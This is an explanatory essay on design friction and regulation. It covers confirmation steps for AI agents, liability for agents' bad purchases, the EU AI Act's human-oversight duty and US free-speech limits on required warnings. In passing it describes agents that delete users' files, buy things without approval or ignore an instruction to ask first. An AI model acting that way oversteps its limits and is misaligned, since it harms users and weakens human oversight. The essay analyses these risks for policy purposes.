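Companies sometimes restore friction after something goes wrong. In April 2020, after strangers had repeatedly broken into video meetings, Zoom turned on passwords and waiting rooms by default for many users. Character.AI restricted teenagers' access to its chatbots after families sued it over harm to their children, including a teenager's suicide. In both cases, the harm was public and easy to connect to the company.

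Few agent errors attract that much attention. A person who loses a folder may restore it from a backup or never discover that the agent deleted it. Companies therefore need to look for failures before the public does. OpenAI hired attackers to test its dots and revised the dots' confirmation policy after the attackers found weaknesses.

### Who pays for an agent's mistake

A company that has to pay for harm has a reason to measure it. In the earlier example, the confirmation step cost the company $1,000 in revenue and prevented $25,000 in losses. The company makes more money without the step if users bear all the losses, but keeping it is more profitable once the company bears more than 4% of them. Even partial liability can therefore change the decision, provided the company has a reasonable estimate of how often the losses occur.

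Nobody has settled who should bear the loss when an agent makes a bad purchase. Wagman gives the example of a family that asks an agent to plan a $5,000 holiday. The agent books non-refundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. The family authorised the spending, and the sellers delivered what the agent ordered. Card dispute rules may help in some cases, but they don't make clear who should pay for an agent's poor judgement.

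Better records solve only part of this problem. Google's Agent Payments Protocol uses digital signatures to record what a user asked for and approved. The records can show what information each party received, according to Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), but they don't help a customer whose agent buys something unapproved. Wagman points out that a signature also can't prove the agent understood the user's wishes.

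Wagman suggests that the loss could fall on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. Similarly, when the card industry introduced chips, it made companies that had not adopted them bear certain losses from counterfeit cards, which gave those companies a strong reason to upgrade. Under a comparable rule for agents, a provider might have to reimburse a customer for a non-refundable booking if its agent ignored an instruction to ask first. The provider would then have a financial reason to keep the confirmation step.

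The companies writing the standards for agent payments are unlikely to agree on such a rule by themselves, because each would prefer that another company bear the loss. Their incentives could also get worse. OpenAI takes no share of Wallet purchases at launch, but a company that later earned a fee on each sale would lose that fee whenever an approval request led a user to change their mind.

Rules that apply to every competitor also ease the pressure. A shop that adds an identity check on its own may lose customers to shops without one. Europe's two-factor rules for online payments require the check at every shop, so customers have less reason to go elsewhere.

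### The EU's duty of human oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. For some systems that identify people from a distance, such as by their faces, two qualified people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

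This duty covers fewer products than its wording might suggest. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and managing critical infrastructure, but an agent that buys groceries or edits a hobbyist's code would not normally count. According to the National Law Review, an EU amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the requirements to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Commercial pressure can therefore shape companies' designs for at least another year before the requirements apply.

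Regulators will also have to decide what makes oversight effective. A company could point to an "approve" button as proof that a person was in charge, even if people pressed it without reading. Regulators could instead ask for the catch rate, which is the share of deliberately planted errors that reviewers notice. Mitchell and colleagues note that existing oversight frameworks list what overseers should be able to do but offer little on whether they realistically can.

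The duty could protect the wrong kind of friction. The Act requires oversight by people, so a company could not rely on an automated check alone, however many dangerous actions the check caught. But Article 14 does not require a person to approve every action, so a company could combine an automated check with plan review and a way for people to stop the system.

### Regulating the design instead of the content

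The legal scholar Brett Frischmann and Susan Benesch, founder of the Dangerous Speech Project, make a broader case for requiring friction by law in *Friction-in-Design Regulation as 21st Century Time, Place, and Manner Restriction* (2023). They argue that governments could regulate how quickly and easily digital services let people act, without regulating what people say.

Their title refers to a long-standing principle in US free-speech law. For example, a city can limit the volume of a concert in a park, whatever the musicians are singing about. Courts generally accept such a rule if it does not depend on the content of the speech, is narrowly tailored to an important public interest and leaves people other good ways to communicate. A law that capped message forwarding, as WhatsApp does voluntarily, could qualify because the cap would apply to true and false messages alike.

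Such a law might be hard to defend if the friction slowed reliable outlets at least as much as unreliable ones, as Ershov and Morales found on Twitter. The government would have to show that the law served its purpose without restricting much more speech than necessary. Twitter's friction also had a larger effect on liberal outlets, but that would not necessarily make a similar law unlawful, because a rule can be neutral even if it happens to affect some speakers more than others.

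### When a required warning becomes compelled speech

Laws that require a warning also face a First Amendment objection in the United States, because the amendment limits the government's power to make companies express a message as well as its power to silence them. The Supreme Court's 1985 *Zauderer* decision gives governments more freedom to require companies to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about their own services. Companies that challenge a warning therefore often argue that its content is disputed.

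Courts can treat warnings and barriers differently. A Texas law required pornography sites to check visitors' ages and display warnings about pornography's effects on health. In March 2024, a federal appeals court allowed the age checks but kept the warnings blocked because the health claims were controversial. The Supreme Court upheld the age checks in June 2025, in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, and did not rule on the warnings. The age checks add far more friction than the warnings, but they do not make sites endorse a disputed claim.

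Two weeks after its decision on the Texas law, the same appeals court accepted graphic health warnings on cigarette packets because it considered them factual and uncontroversial. The strength of the scientific evidence can therefore decide whether a court upholds a warning. Researchers have studied smoking for decades, but there is much less evidence about the effects of chatbots.

A ruling on social media concerns notices more like the break reminders that some states require of chatbots. A Colorado law would require platforms to show young users notices about social media's effects on their health and developing brains, for example after an hour of use. In November 2025, a federal judge temporarily blocked the law at the request of NetChoice, a technology industry group, finding that it probably violated the First Amendment. The preliminary ruling came from one trial court, so it does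 not bind judges elsewhere.

Under these cases, a notice that a chatbot is not human should be relatively easy to defend, because it is short and true. A suggestion to take a break is harder to classify because it is closer to advice than to fact. A warning that chatbots damage teenagers' mental health would be the most vulnerable of the three while the evidence remains disputed. A hard time limit does not compel any message, but a company could argue that it restricts users' access to speech. That argument depends partly on whether a chatbot's output counts as speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to decide that it does.

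Free-speech objections should matter less for most of the friction around agents. A rule that made an agent wait before sending a large payment, or keep deleted files for a month, would regulate what the software does without requiring the company to deliver a message. Lawmakers may therefore find it easier to require a delay or a way to undo an action than to require a warning.
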